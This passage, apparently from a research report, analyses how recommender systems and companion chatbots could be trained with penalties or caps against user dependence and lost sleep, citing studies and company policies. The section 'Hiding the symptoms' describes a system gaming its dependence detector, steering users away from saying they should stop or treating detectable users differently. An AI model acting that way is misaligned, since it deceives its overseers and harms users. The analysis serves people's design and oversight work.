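A scores higher once the penalty weight exceeds 0.3. Each unit of dependence adds 0.3 to the daily chance of a visit, so under a smaller weight, more dependence still raises the score. If the detector registers only a third of the dependence, the weight must exceed 0.9.

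In this example, the system does best by creating as much dependence as it can when the penalty weight is below 0.3, and as little as it can when the weight is above 0.3. Real systems would probably respond more gradually, but an engineer who set the weight slightly too low could still get almost no protection.

A Lagrange multiplier links the two forms. Write *R*(π) for a policy's expected total reward and *H*(π) for its expected total harm, and define

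$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(H(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For any fixed λ, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises *L* is the one that maximises the penalised reward. The difference is that nobody has to choose λ in advance. Training raises it while harm exceeds the cap and lowers it while harm is below the cap:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(H(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

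where η is a small step size. Suppose that the cap is 1.0 over the ten days and η is 0.05. Training starts with λ = 0 and therefore picks B, which exceeds the cap by 4.2, so λ rises to 0.21. B still wins, and λ rises to 0.42. Now A wins, its harm equals the cap, and λ stays where it is.

If the detector registered only a third of the dependence, λ would keep rising until measured harm met the cap, but a measured total of 1.0 would be a real total of 3.0. A policy that held dependence at 0.3 every day would satisfy the cap, and the user's expected welfare over ten days would be 2.36 instead of 4.24. With a cap, engineers don't have to guess the weight, but they still need to know how much dependence the detector misses.

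### Limits that serve engagement

Kuaishou has used the cap form in its live app, but with minimum levels for other kinds of engagement instead of a cap on harm. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, maximise watch time while trying to keep signals such as likes, shares and comments from falling too far. They first train a separate policy for each of these signals, then train the watch-time policy to stay close to them. In a live test, they compared this method with combining watch time and the other signals into one weighted reward. The table gives changes relative to the app's usual ranking model.

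| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Comments fell under both methods, which the researchers attributed to a natural trade-off between watch time and comments. The two-stage method only nudges the watch-time policy towards the other policies, so comments can still fall. For the same reason, harm could still rise under a cap enforced this way.

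The team ran offline tests on a public dataset of 68 million video views, in which users pressed a "hate" button on about one view in 2,000. When the team combined all the signals into one reward, the estimated rate of "hate" presses rose by 28% relative to a policy that imitated the logged recommendations, because watch time drowned out such a rare signal. When they predicted each signal separately before combining them, the rate fell by 8%, and under the full two-stage method it fell by 19%. A label for compulsive use would also be rare, so it would probably need its own predictor. Systems that do this already run at scale, but "hate" presses concern particular videos and could miss compulsive use by someone like Ben, who may like every video he watches at two in the morning.

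Suggesting breaks sounds closer to what Ben needs. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, train a system to decide how often to interrupt each user. They borrow a model from ecology in which predators multiply until they run out of prey. Here, use grows while the user's interest is high, but heavy use eats up the interest, and then use collapses. Breaks let the interest recover. The share of recommendations that the system should replace with breaks is

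$$p^* = \max\left(1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\beta},\; 0\right),$$

where α is how fast use fades by itself and β is how strongly recommendations increase it.

The system chooses this share to maximise long-term use. If α/β is 0.4, it replaces one recommendation in five with a break, and the formulas imply that long-run use rises by about 4%. If α/β is 0.25, it replaces half, and use rises by a third. If α/β is 0.5 or more, the user gets no breaks. So the people most strongly pulled by recommendations get the most breaks, and those breaks increase their use of the app.

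In a test on 1,000 simulated users, built from real film ratings, breaks scheduled by a learned policy raised use by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A fixed rule that imposed a break above a certain level of use raised it by almost as much, 5.74%, but only with a threshold chosen in hindsight. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to wellbeing, and their model has no variable for dependence. It would offer Ben a break only if the break would bring him back more often over time.

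### A label that isn't just heavy use

The simplest penalty would reduce the system's reward for long sessions, and researchers have tried this on simulated users. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) also simulates users, but it tests no penalty. Its simulated user combines habit with planning, and its recommender learns which of four kinds of content the user responds to best. The recommender learned this well enough to draw users into what the paper calls addiction.

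The paper counts a simulated user as addicted if they don't follow the policy that is best for them in the long run. This definition is too broad to identify compulsion. When the researchers changed the simulation so that users never encountered the healthy state, many more counted as addicted. These users were not acting against a considered wish, because they had never learned that something better existed.

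The follow-up, *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), adds the penalty. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. A second module earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

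With two engagement modules and no penalty, most users who found most of the content addictive became addicted. With one engagement module and one penalty module, more users alternated between the app and healthy activities, but over time many left. Letting both modules learn from every interaction kept more users alternating in this way. Livella and colleagues treat the departures as a sustainability problem. They are one for the company, but leaving may be the best outcome for someone who finds most of the content addictive.

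The researchers built this simulation so that prolonged use causes harm. In a real app, the same penalty would lower the system's reward as much for Anna's sixty messages as for Ben's.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, try to extract a better label from viewing logs. They adapt the economists' idea of a stock built up by past consumption, and fit the formula

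$$\hat p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2} bC^2 + wCT$$

to each session. Here $\hat p$ is a preference score made from predicted clicks and the share of each video that the user watched, *C* is a measure of time spent on the current video, and *T* is a discounted total of the time spent on earlier ones. If *w* is positive, earlier watching makes further watching more attractive, and the researchers call *w* the strength of addiction.

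This measure differs from heavy use. In data from 10,000 volunteers, *w* was close to zero for people with fewer than 100 views, highest for those with 100 to 200, and moderate for those with more than 300. But nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted to watch less. A viewer who gets more absorbed in a good series as it goes on would also have a positive *w*. Sessions also end after an hour's gap, so the formula can't show whether someone keeps coming back against their own wishes.

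To find that out, a company has to ask people. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) combined a survey with four weeks of Facebook's server logs, and defined problematic use as use that negatively affects a person's life and is hard for them to control. On that broad definition, it estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had a problem. These users were 2.6 times as likely as others to deactivate their accounts, perhaps to limit their use, so repeated deactivation might be a better sign of compulsion than hours of use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) also combines the two kinds of data, for TikTok, and defines addiction by harm rather than amount of use.

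*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) uses regret as the label and tries to predict which sessions a person will regret, based on their situation and data from wearable sensors. Regret should separate Anna from Ben fairly well. Conflict with other goals would be a worse label because it is too common. The paper cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with something else the person considers important.

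An existing method labels compulsive use by surveying a sample of users and training a model to predict their answers from their logs. There seems to be no published case of a company using such a label as a penalty in training.

### What would the user have done otherwise?

Even with a perfect label, too heavy a penalty could teach the system the wrong behaviour. Suppose a company isn't sure how much its detector misses and sets the penalty weight at 1.2 to be safe, but the detector is in fact accurate. A user arrives with a dependence of 0.6, acquired on another app. Each day she adds 0.68 to the score through visits and loses it 0.72 through the penalty. The system would score slightly higher if she left for good, because users who have left add neither visits nor measured harm. It could therefore learn to treat dependent users coldly until they leave, including the housebound man whose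 companion chatbot may be doing him good.

The penalty should therefore cover only the dependence that the system causes, which is the difference between how dependent the user is and how dependent she would have been without the system. Nobody can observe the second quantity for an individual.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. They target changes in what people like, not dependence. As a stand-in for having no recommender, they use one that picks items at random.

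The training objective then adds up three scores for the items a user chooses. The first is based on her preferences at the time, the second on the preferences she started with, and the third on those she would have developed under random recommendations. A system that gets high engagement only by changing what users like does badly on the last two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, in a setting they designed so that a recommender could gain by shifting the users' preferences. Each figure is a total over one simulated history, and higher is better.

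| Preferences used to judge the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which isn't surprising, since the penalised system was trained to maximise it. Engagement fell by 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, but few companies would agree.

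Those figures assume full knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained and evaluated systems with the learned model of users, the penalised system still scored higher. But the estimated total for the unpenalised system was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Overestimating the harmful system's total this much would make the penalty too small.

Random recommendations are also the wrong comparison for dependence, because a person can become dependent on an app whatever it shows. The app has to be compared with less use of it, or with a different version. Randomly assigning consenting users to the conditions being compared gives the average effect and, with enough people, the effect on groups such as new users or teenagers. It does not give the effect on an individual such as Ben.

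### Harm that appears weeks later

Discounting, which reduces the value of later rewards, would shrink a penalty for harm that takes time to develop. RLUR, Kuaishou's system for shortening return times, multiplies a later outcome by 0.95 for every session in between. For somebody who opens the app three times a day, harm that appears after a month would count at about 1% of its full value, so the penalty weight would have to be about a hundred times larger to compensate.

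In Kuaishou's constrained method, each signal can have its own predictor and discount factor, so engineers can discount harm separately. With a factor of 0.999, the same harm would keep 91% of its size. But a person's state a month later reflects hundreds of recommendations and everything else that has happened to them, so learning which recommendations mattered would take a great deal of data.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in chatbot mode trained for long-term wellbeing. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy may be a good reply, but repeating it over several weeks can stop her from facing the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise the repetition.

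They propose three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Scores for individual replies, based on behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or keeping comfort separate from agreement.
- A model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from the part that has happened so far.
- Direct comparison of whole conversations by their results, such as how much the user later regretted them.

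All three depend on following up with people. Researchers would need later outcomes both to check the scores and to train the predictive model. The signals that are easier to collect let a company gather these data less often, but it must still gather them. Anderson and colleagues suggest opt-in questions days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate chatbots and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. This order is sensible, though the paper only argues for it and reports no experiment.

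### Hiding the symptoms

Once a detector's output is part of the reward, training will reinforce behaviour that exploits the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector looks for messages in which users say they ought to stop. A chatbot could reduce the penalty by making fewer people stay against their wishes, but it would probably be easier to learn ways of keeping people from saying they ought to stop, such as changing the subject when somebody mentions the time.

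One response is to keep adding penalties during training, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does with a chatbot that talks to people about matters such as sleep and mood. A penalty created at training step 117 covers replies that elaborately rephrase the user's last message without adding anything, and one from step 152 covers replies broken up with dashes to look deeper than they are. Penalties for lecturing and for needlessly detailed instructions followed at steps 177 and 187. These faults are visible in the replies, but a user's unspoken wish to stop is much harder to spot.

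When compulsive use is rare, random errors mean that most of the users a detector flags will be false alarms. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to approach them individually, but less of one for training, which only compares policies. Let *h* now be the share of users who are dependent, and suppose the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags a share of 0.05 + 0.9*h*. The 0.05 is the same under both policies and cancels out, so A wins once the weight exceeds 0.33, slightly more than the original 0.3.

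That calculation fails if the detector's errors depend on what the system does. Suppose the detector works on only one user in three, and the chatbot can identify those users. It can follow policy A with them and policy B with everyone else, and no penalty weight will prevent this. Chatbots trained on simulated users have already learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently.

A system could learn to hide the symptoms of compulsive use from any known detector. A company can keep a second measure out of training, such as interviews with a random sample of users, conducted by people who don't work on the product. If the detector's readings improve but the interviews show no improvement, the system is probably hiding the symptoms. The interviews will stay informative only if the company doesn't also use them to choose among hundreds of versions of the system.

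### Who sets the weight, and who agrees to be watched?

The penalty weight sets how many visits a unit of dependence is worth, and data can't determine that value. In the ten-day example, switching from B to A reduces the company's visits by 19%, so a team responsible for the number of visits has a reason to choose a weight below 0.3. A regulator or other outsider would find a cap easier to set, because it can be defined in terms of harm alone. For example, a cap could prohibit a product from raising the share of compulsive users by more than a certain amount.

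A good detector of compulsive use would also be valuable to a company that wanted more of it, because the company could reverse the sign of the penalty's weight. Xu and colleagues use their measure of addiction to look for recommendations that reduce addiction. In their simulation, showing more varied and less popular videos turned *w* negative and brought the point of peak addiction forward from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, though viewers may simply have found the less popular videos duller. But Xu and colleagues also write that a company could use the same tool to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout".

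Anderson and colleagues would leave much of the choice to users. In their proposed mode, the user decides whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think things through with her or challenge her. The chatbot has to give brief reasons when it disagrees, and she can overrule it or switch the mode off. The company has to disclose what each mode is optimised for. This answers the charge of paternalism well, and is better than having engineers pick a penalty weight in private.

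It helps Ben less, because he has to opt in and can opt out again at one in the morning. Delaying the opt-out would help. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, changes to people's time limits took effect the next day, and most people kept their limits. The default chatbot would also keep learning from immediate approval. The paper accepts this on the grounds that approval is a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding and summarising.

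Consent raises a similar difficulty. The best labels need follow-up questions, access to conversations or data from wearable sensors, and people can reasonably refuse any of these. The people who agree may differ from the people the product harms. A company could train a detector on volunteers and apply it to everybody, but it would then be inferring compulsive use in people who never agreed to that. Anderson and colleagues answer the privacy objection by pointing out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention without anyone auditing the long-term effects. But a guess that somebody can't control their use is more sensitive than a count of their messages, and would do more damage if it leaked. No existing method of asking for consent gives a company both full coverage and everyone's agreement.

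### Leaving use out of the reward

A company could avoid most of these problems by not rewarding use. In the ten-day example, B's advantage comes entirely from the reward for visits. Without that reward, training doesn't favour B, so the company needs no detector, penalty weight or monitoring to counteract it.

Other signals can still reward use, though. Suppose users give a thumbs-up on 10% of visits under either policy, and the company rewards the total number. B gets 0.66 over ten days and A gets 0.53, so B still scores 24% higher. Rewarding the average rating per visit would avoid this. The company would also have to stop choosing versions by how much people use them, which is how use came to shape Meta's character chatbots.

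Removing use from the reward also loses information, because people sometimes leave when a product gets worse. A drop in use, for example, revealed a problem with a Meta chatbot that its reward model had scored highly. Rewarding use but penalising dependence keeps that information, and in principle it lets a system pursue use that people are glad of. A company that measures dependence badly will miss some harm under either approach, but if it rewards use, training will also push the system towards the harm that the detector misses, because that harm still earns reward.

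Removal also doesn't push the system towards A. A chatbot trained only to be helpful or likeable might still make people dependent, like the programmer who can no longer work without one. To catch this, a company would still have to measure dependence, but it could do so in an occasional random sample and use the result to decide whether to withdraw a version. It would need only an average for each version, taken from a few thousand volunteers, rather than a score for every user. Because the measure would not be used in training, the chatbot could not be trained to game it.

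## What would a training penalty for lost sleep require?

A penalty for lost sleep looks easier to build than one for compulsive use, because it doesn't require knowing what the user wished she had done. Most people sleep at predictable hours, and an app's log holds the time of every message and video. If Ben sends a message at one in the morning and his next at seven, he can't have slept for more than six hours in between.

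The value of sleep is also fairly well established. According to NewsChannel 5's *Teens need to press pause on late-night doomscrolling*, two American medical academies recommend eight to ten hours a night for teenagers. It also describes a 2013 experiment in which healthy adolescents felt slightly more anxious, angry, confused and tired during a week of six and a half hours a night than during a week of ten. The usual minimum for adults under 65 is seven hours. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) has language models base advice on this figure but instructs them not to present it as anyone's exact requirement or apply it to a single short night, and a penalty would need the same caution.

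### The night counts as time away

Some existing rewards may favour less sleep. RLUR, Kuaishou's system for bringing users back sooner, minimises the total time between sessions, and the objective that Cai and colleagues published makes no exception for the night. Suppose a user normally closes the app at 23:30 and opens it again at 07:30, a gap of eight hours. If the app keeps her until 00:30 and she gets up at the same time, the gap falls to seven hours and the score improves. The extra hour of watching also earns reward. The score would improve even more if she woke at 03:00 and looked at the app for ten minutes, because two gaps of about four hours would replace one long one.

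RLUR would learn to shorten users' sleep only if some of its ranking weights reliably kept people up or woke them earlier. This is an inference from the objective, not a finding about Kuaishou or any other platform.

A company could remove this incentive without measuring anybody's sleep by not counting the hours between 23:00 and 07:00. The gaps of eight and seven hours would then both count as thirty minutes. The company would also have to ignore returns during those hours, or a visit at 03:00 would look like an immediate return. But any reward for watch time would still favour keeping her up, so the company would need a penalty to train the system to let her go.

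### Minutes in the sleep window

One candidate is the number of minutes a person uses the product during her usual sleeping hours, above her own baseline:

$$h_t = \max(0,\; m_t - b),$$

where $m_t$ is her use in that window on night *t* and *b* is her average. If she normally spends 10 minutes on the app between 23:30 and 07:30, and one night spends 55, the harm for that night is 45. The company could subtract this from the reward or cap it, as with compulsive use.

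The baseline is meant to avoid penalising the system for habits users already had, but it also excludes harm that has become routine from the penalty. Ben has stayed up until one for months, so his late use is his baseline and the penalty is zero. If the company infers his sleeping hours from the gaps in his log, it will conclude that they start at one.

A moving baseline hides slow changes as well. Suppose a user's late use grows by one minute a week, and the baseline is her average over the previous four weeks. The penalty never covers more than 2.5 minutes a night, although after a year she is spending 52 more minutes a night on the app. Fixing the baseline at her first month would solve this, but it would no longer be a fair comparison if she had a baby or changed jobs.

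Relying on clock time causes other errors. The penalty applies when a nurse opens the app at 03:00 during a night shift, though she loses no sleep to it, and doesn't apply when the app keeps her up at noon, when she should be in bed. If the company uses home time, the penalty also applies when someone who has flown from London to New York watches videos at 20:00, because it is 01:00 in London. If the company switches to local time, she may wake at 04:00, fully rested, and the penalty would apply to her reading until 07:00. Letting people enter their own sleeping hours would help in both cases, if they kept them up to date.

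Existing studies may be a poor guide to users who work shifts, have children or take sleep medication. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, which restricted social media use among 67 students and tracked their sleep with watches, excluded all three groups.

Insomnia is harder to deal with because the user is losing sleep, but the product may not be the cause. The Winston Center at the University of North Carolina describes a study of 59 American high-school students who woke nearly three times a night. They stayed awake longer when they used their phones more around these wakings. The phones may have kept them awake, but longer wakings also leave more time for phone use. A chatbot penalised for every late conversation could learn to be curt with someone who is lonely and can't sleep.

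The penalty would also count against a chatbot that helps people fall asleep. In *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, participants slept better after two weeks with a chatbot built for this purpose, though the study did not randomly assign people to use it. The evidence for such chatbots is inconsistent, according to the review *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*. In one study it covers, the proportion of people who slept too little rose by 6% after four weeks.

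Apps log some minutes while the user is asleep. If a video replays until the user scrolls, a person who falls asleep holding her phone may appear to watch for hours. A company could discard long stretches without a touch, but it would find it harder to recognise a father who watches videos at four in the morning because he is up feeding a baby.

The penalty can also improve an app's figures without improving anyone's sleep, if people stay up using something else. In a British trial of social media restrictions in 2026, teenagers commonly got round the limits by using tablets, laptops and old phones, according to CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows*. LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested* reports that some used the apps more intensively before the cut-off. A system trained with a penalty that starts at 23:30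 might similarly learn to make the preceding half hour as gripping as possible.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A company could encourage people to go to bed instead of changing the reward. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried this from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep.

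The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and gave the other 90% the usual ranking. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips for users in the campaign, and it removed the bonus once a clip had appeared in a user's feed. Each of these users therefore received at most one boosted clip, on a platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day.

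Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Most of the campaign group never received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by about 93% among people who received a reminder but would not have received one without the campaign.

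Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People who never opened the app at night during the experiment showed no effect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not apply to.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to preference discovery. The recommender had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that these users liked them. The campaign showed them one, and their response provided new information about their tastes. The recommender then suggested more related kinds of videos, even after the bonus ended. Over the following eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the campaign group than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% larger, while books'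 was 2.4% smaller. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds tended to gain most.

The evidence that the campaign increased late-night use is strong, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues used what the recommender later showed people to infer what it had learned. Celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% in the following weeks, much less than games. The researchers expected the recommender to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the app matching videos to users better, though they can't fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform.

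The experiment tested added content, not a penalty. The recommender still ranked videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares at three in the morning, so extra viewing after a reminder could count as success. Under a penalty for late-night minutes, that extra viewing would have counted against showing similar videos at that hour. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust reminders in a system that rewards use, but it doesn't suggest that a penalty would backfire. Luo and colleagues also measured time on the app, not sleep, so some of the extra use may have replaced time on another app.

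They suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover hidden tastes but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to bed.

### How much sleep does late use cost?

To set the size of the penalty, a company needs to know how much sleep users lose for each minute of late use. A Columbia University study published in October 2026 gives some of the best figures for teenagers. It combined automatic phone records with sleep data from Fitbit wristbands for 425 Americans over more than 7,500 nights. For each 30 minutes more than usual that teenagers spent on their phones after 10 p.m., they fell asleep about 26 minutes later, woke 11 minutes later and slept 13 minutes less, according to Business News This Week's *Late-Night Smartphone Use Linked to Poorer Sleep Among Teens*.

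If the phone caused the whole difference, each extra minute of use would reduce sleep by about 0.43 minutes. A penalty that treated every minute of late use as a lost minute of sleep would then count more than twice the sleep actually lost. People who can get up later would probably lose less.

Comparing teenagers with themselves on other nights rules out that heavy phone users are simply people who always sleep badly. But a quarrel with a friend could keep someone both awake and on her phone, and the researchers say their study can't establish causation.

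A review of 25 similar studies, covering 4,562 people aged 3 to 25, found a smaller effect. People fell asleep slightly later on days with more screen time, but their total sleep did not change significantly (Contemporary Pediatrics, *Modest effects of daily screen time found on youth sleep*, 2026). The correlation between screen time and falling asleep later was 0.079, so screen time accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Timing may explain part of the disagreement with the Columbia study, whose figures for lost sleep are for use after 10 p.m., when extra use is more likely to displace sleep. In the review, screen use after bedtime was also more strongly linked to poor self-rated sleep than use earlier in the evening.

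One study of adults found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Sleep and smartphone use*, Decorte, Poels and colleagues (2026) followed 68 Belgians with iPhones and Apple Watches for two weeks. The participants slept slightly more on days when they used their phones more in bed. Going to bed early could explain this, since it leaves more time for both phone use and sleep.

Experiments could settle the direction of cause and effect, but recent ones are weak. The British trial assigned teenagers in 309 households to a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a social media curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or removal of the apps. All three groups reported better sleep after a month, and the curfew had the most consistent benefits. But every group faced some restriction, participants judged their own sleep, and those who complied received a £20 bonus.

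Two small experiments measured sleep with wrist sensors. In *Effects of a five-day evening smartphone restriction on sleep*, 28 students gave up phones and similar devices after 6 p.m. The half who were less afraid of being without their phones slept 45 minutes longer, but the study had no control group. *Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation* randomly assigned 30 students to two kinds of restriction. The share of time in bed spent asleep rose more among students who cut down gradually, with guidance and breathing exercises, than among those who stopped using their phones two hours before bed from the start. This suggests that how people cut down matters, but it doesn't show how much sleep they had lost because of their phones.

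The older *Digital Addiction* experiment did have a randomised control group, and its participants reported losing less sleep to their phones when they used them less. Late use therefore probably makes some people lose sleep, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable figure to put in a reward. None of these studies looked at companion chatbots, which may keep people up more or less than a video feed does.

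### What a watch would add

A company could get a better estimate of lost sleep by combining its logs with data from watches. *The CAST-framework* (2026), a proposal for studying social media use in context, reports no known public dataset that records the kind of use, its timing and the timing of its effects together. Watch data would show that the nurse sleeps during the day and that the person with the replaying video is already asleep, but not whether someone awake at three is awake because of the app.

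Watches also make errors that could hide lost sleep. Decorte and colleagues report that in Apple's own tests, the Apple Watch correctly identified 97.9% of sleep but only 75% of waking time. It detects sleep mainly from movement, so it may well record someone lying still with a phone as asleep, which would make a penalty based on its readings too small.

Users would have to give up a good deal of privacy. Participants in the Belgian study could not export only their sleep records, so they had to hand over all their watch data, and the researchers deleted what they didn't need. Sleep times alone can reveal illness, shift work or a new baby, and a company could use them to work out when a person is awake and easiest to draw back to its product.

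*The CAST-framework* proposes processing data on the user's own device to limit how much raw content leaves it. A phone could likewise compare the watch data with the app's log and send the company only an estimate of the minutes of sleep lost. If volunteers shared these estimates while using randomly assigned versions of the product, the company could estimate how much sleep each version causes users to lose on average without collecting anyone's full sleep record.

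The average might still be wrong for other users. Of the 68 people in the Belgian study, 94% had higher education and only one was a student, so a penalty based on volunteers like these could greatly overstate or understate the harm to teenagers.

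## What do companies and laws require at present?

A measure against dependence can change the reward a system learns from, the replies it gives, the test a company uses to choose which version to launch, or the interface, for example by adding a reminder to take a break. In the ten-day example, policy B won because it got more visits. A break reminder would not remove that advantage, and neither would a rule about how the chatbot talks, unless the rule covered whatever B was doing to create need.

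Most current measures apply to a model's replies or to the interface. Companies can adopt these measures and still judge success by how much people use their products, and legislators can describe them without knowing how a company trains its models.

### Teaching ChatGPT to recommend other people

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, partly to reduce emotional reliance. With advice from clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, then used the guides to train the model and track its progress. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The updated model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

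OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using other language models to check whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The score is the share of replies that comply. OpenAI also estimated the change in live conversations and asked clinicians to compare replies.

| Check | Older model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
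| Estimate for live conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | Replies falling short fell by about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings (n = 507) | GPT-4o | Undesired replies fell by 42% |

Failures fell by 95% on the automated test, more than in either of the other checks. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score low. The same guides shaped both the training and the measurement, so a high score partly shows that the model learned what the graders look for. The clinicians are a more independent check, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their 42% isn't directly comparable to the 95%. They also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

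This training penalises certain kinds of reply but not heavy use, so a chatbot could score 97.6% on this test while its users stayed longer every month. If Ben chats cheerfully about football until one in the morning and never mentions being attached to the chatbot, every reply can pass. The model reply in OpenAI's example ends with a question, so it could easily earn a positive label from a reward model like Chai's, which predicts whether the user will send another message. Ending with a question isn't necessarily a fault, since asking a lonely person what they find hard about other people may help them.

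OpenAI said it would add the test to its standard safety checks for future models, and the system card addendum for GPT-5.1, published that November, includes it. The results can therefore influence which version of a model the company launches, as well as how it trains one. In its October announcement, however, OpenAI did not give a score below which it would hold a model back. Publishing a bad result can still embarrass the company, but managers remain free to weigh that result against a rise in daily users, which OpenAI was also seeking that month.

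### What the behaviour documents promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section called "Respect real-world ties". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, explained that the section is about avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. He described it as "root-level", the document's highest level of authority, which neither developers nor users can override.

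OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, states that the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the closest OpenAI comes to a promise about the reward itself. What it rules out depends on someone's judgement of which time is "non-beneficial", and OpenAI has treated people's return to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful to them.

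Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, plays a crucial role in training its Claude models. The document defines helpfulness as care for people's deep interests and intentions rather than pleasing them. It tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, and treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The reliance of a programmer who is content to let Claude write her code meets that standard, but her logs might look like those of someone whose reliance does not.

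Anthropic also gives a reason to be wary of narrow rules about replies. If training taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. If a similar rule made a companion chatbot keep telling the housebound man to ring his sister, he would probably notice. Anthropic therefore prefers to train judgement where it can, although outsiders find it much harder to test whether a model has good judgement than whether it follows a rule.

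Neither document settles how the company should choose between finished versions, so the company can still base its launch decision on usage. Anthropic's document covers its general-access models, not specialised ones. OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own products won't override the *Model Spec*'s higher-level principles, except where legal compliance requires it, but it only encourages developers who build on its models to do the same.

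In November 2025 the companion company Character.ai stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. This restricts the amount of use, unlike OpenAI's retraining. But it doesn't help adults such as Ben or address what the chatbots learn from adult users.

### Asking people what they want to see

Recommender companies have more experience mixing other signals with engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, and distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue a measure. The company as a whole has a headline goal, such as daily active users. Each team has goals for six to twelve months, which the company assesses by comparing users who received the team's changes with users who didn't. The company also tests each proposed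 change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. At the fourth level, the ranking formula weights predictions about each item. A company can truthfully say that it ranks by what people value and still use daily active users as its measure at the other three levels.

Platforms usually use surveys at the bottom level, asking a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time and training a model to predict everybody else's answers. Five of the seven platforms were already doing this. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are weak for any one post but may still help when a system ranks billions of posts.

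Survey wording matters a good deal. Participants found it hard to get answers below four out of five, because "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube tried a scale from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

Platforms also score items for quality, for instance by marking down clickbait, and two of them have described what happened to use when they did so:

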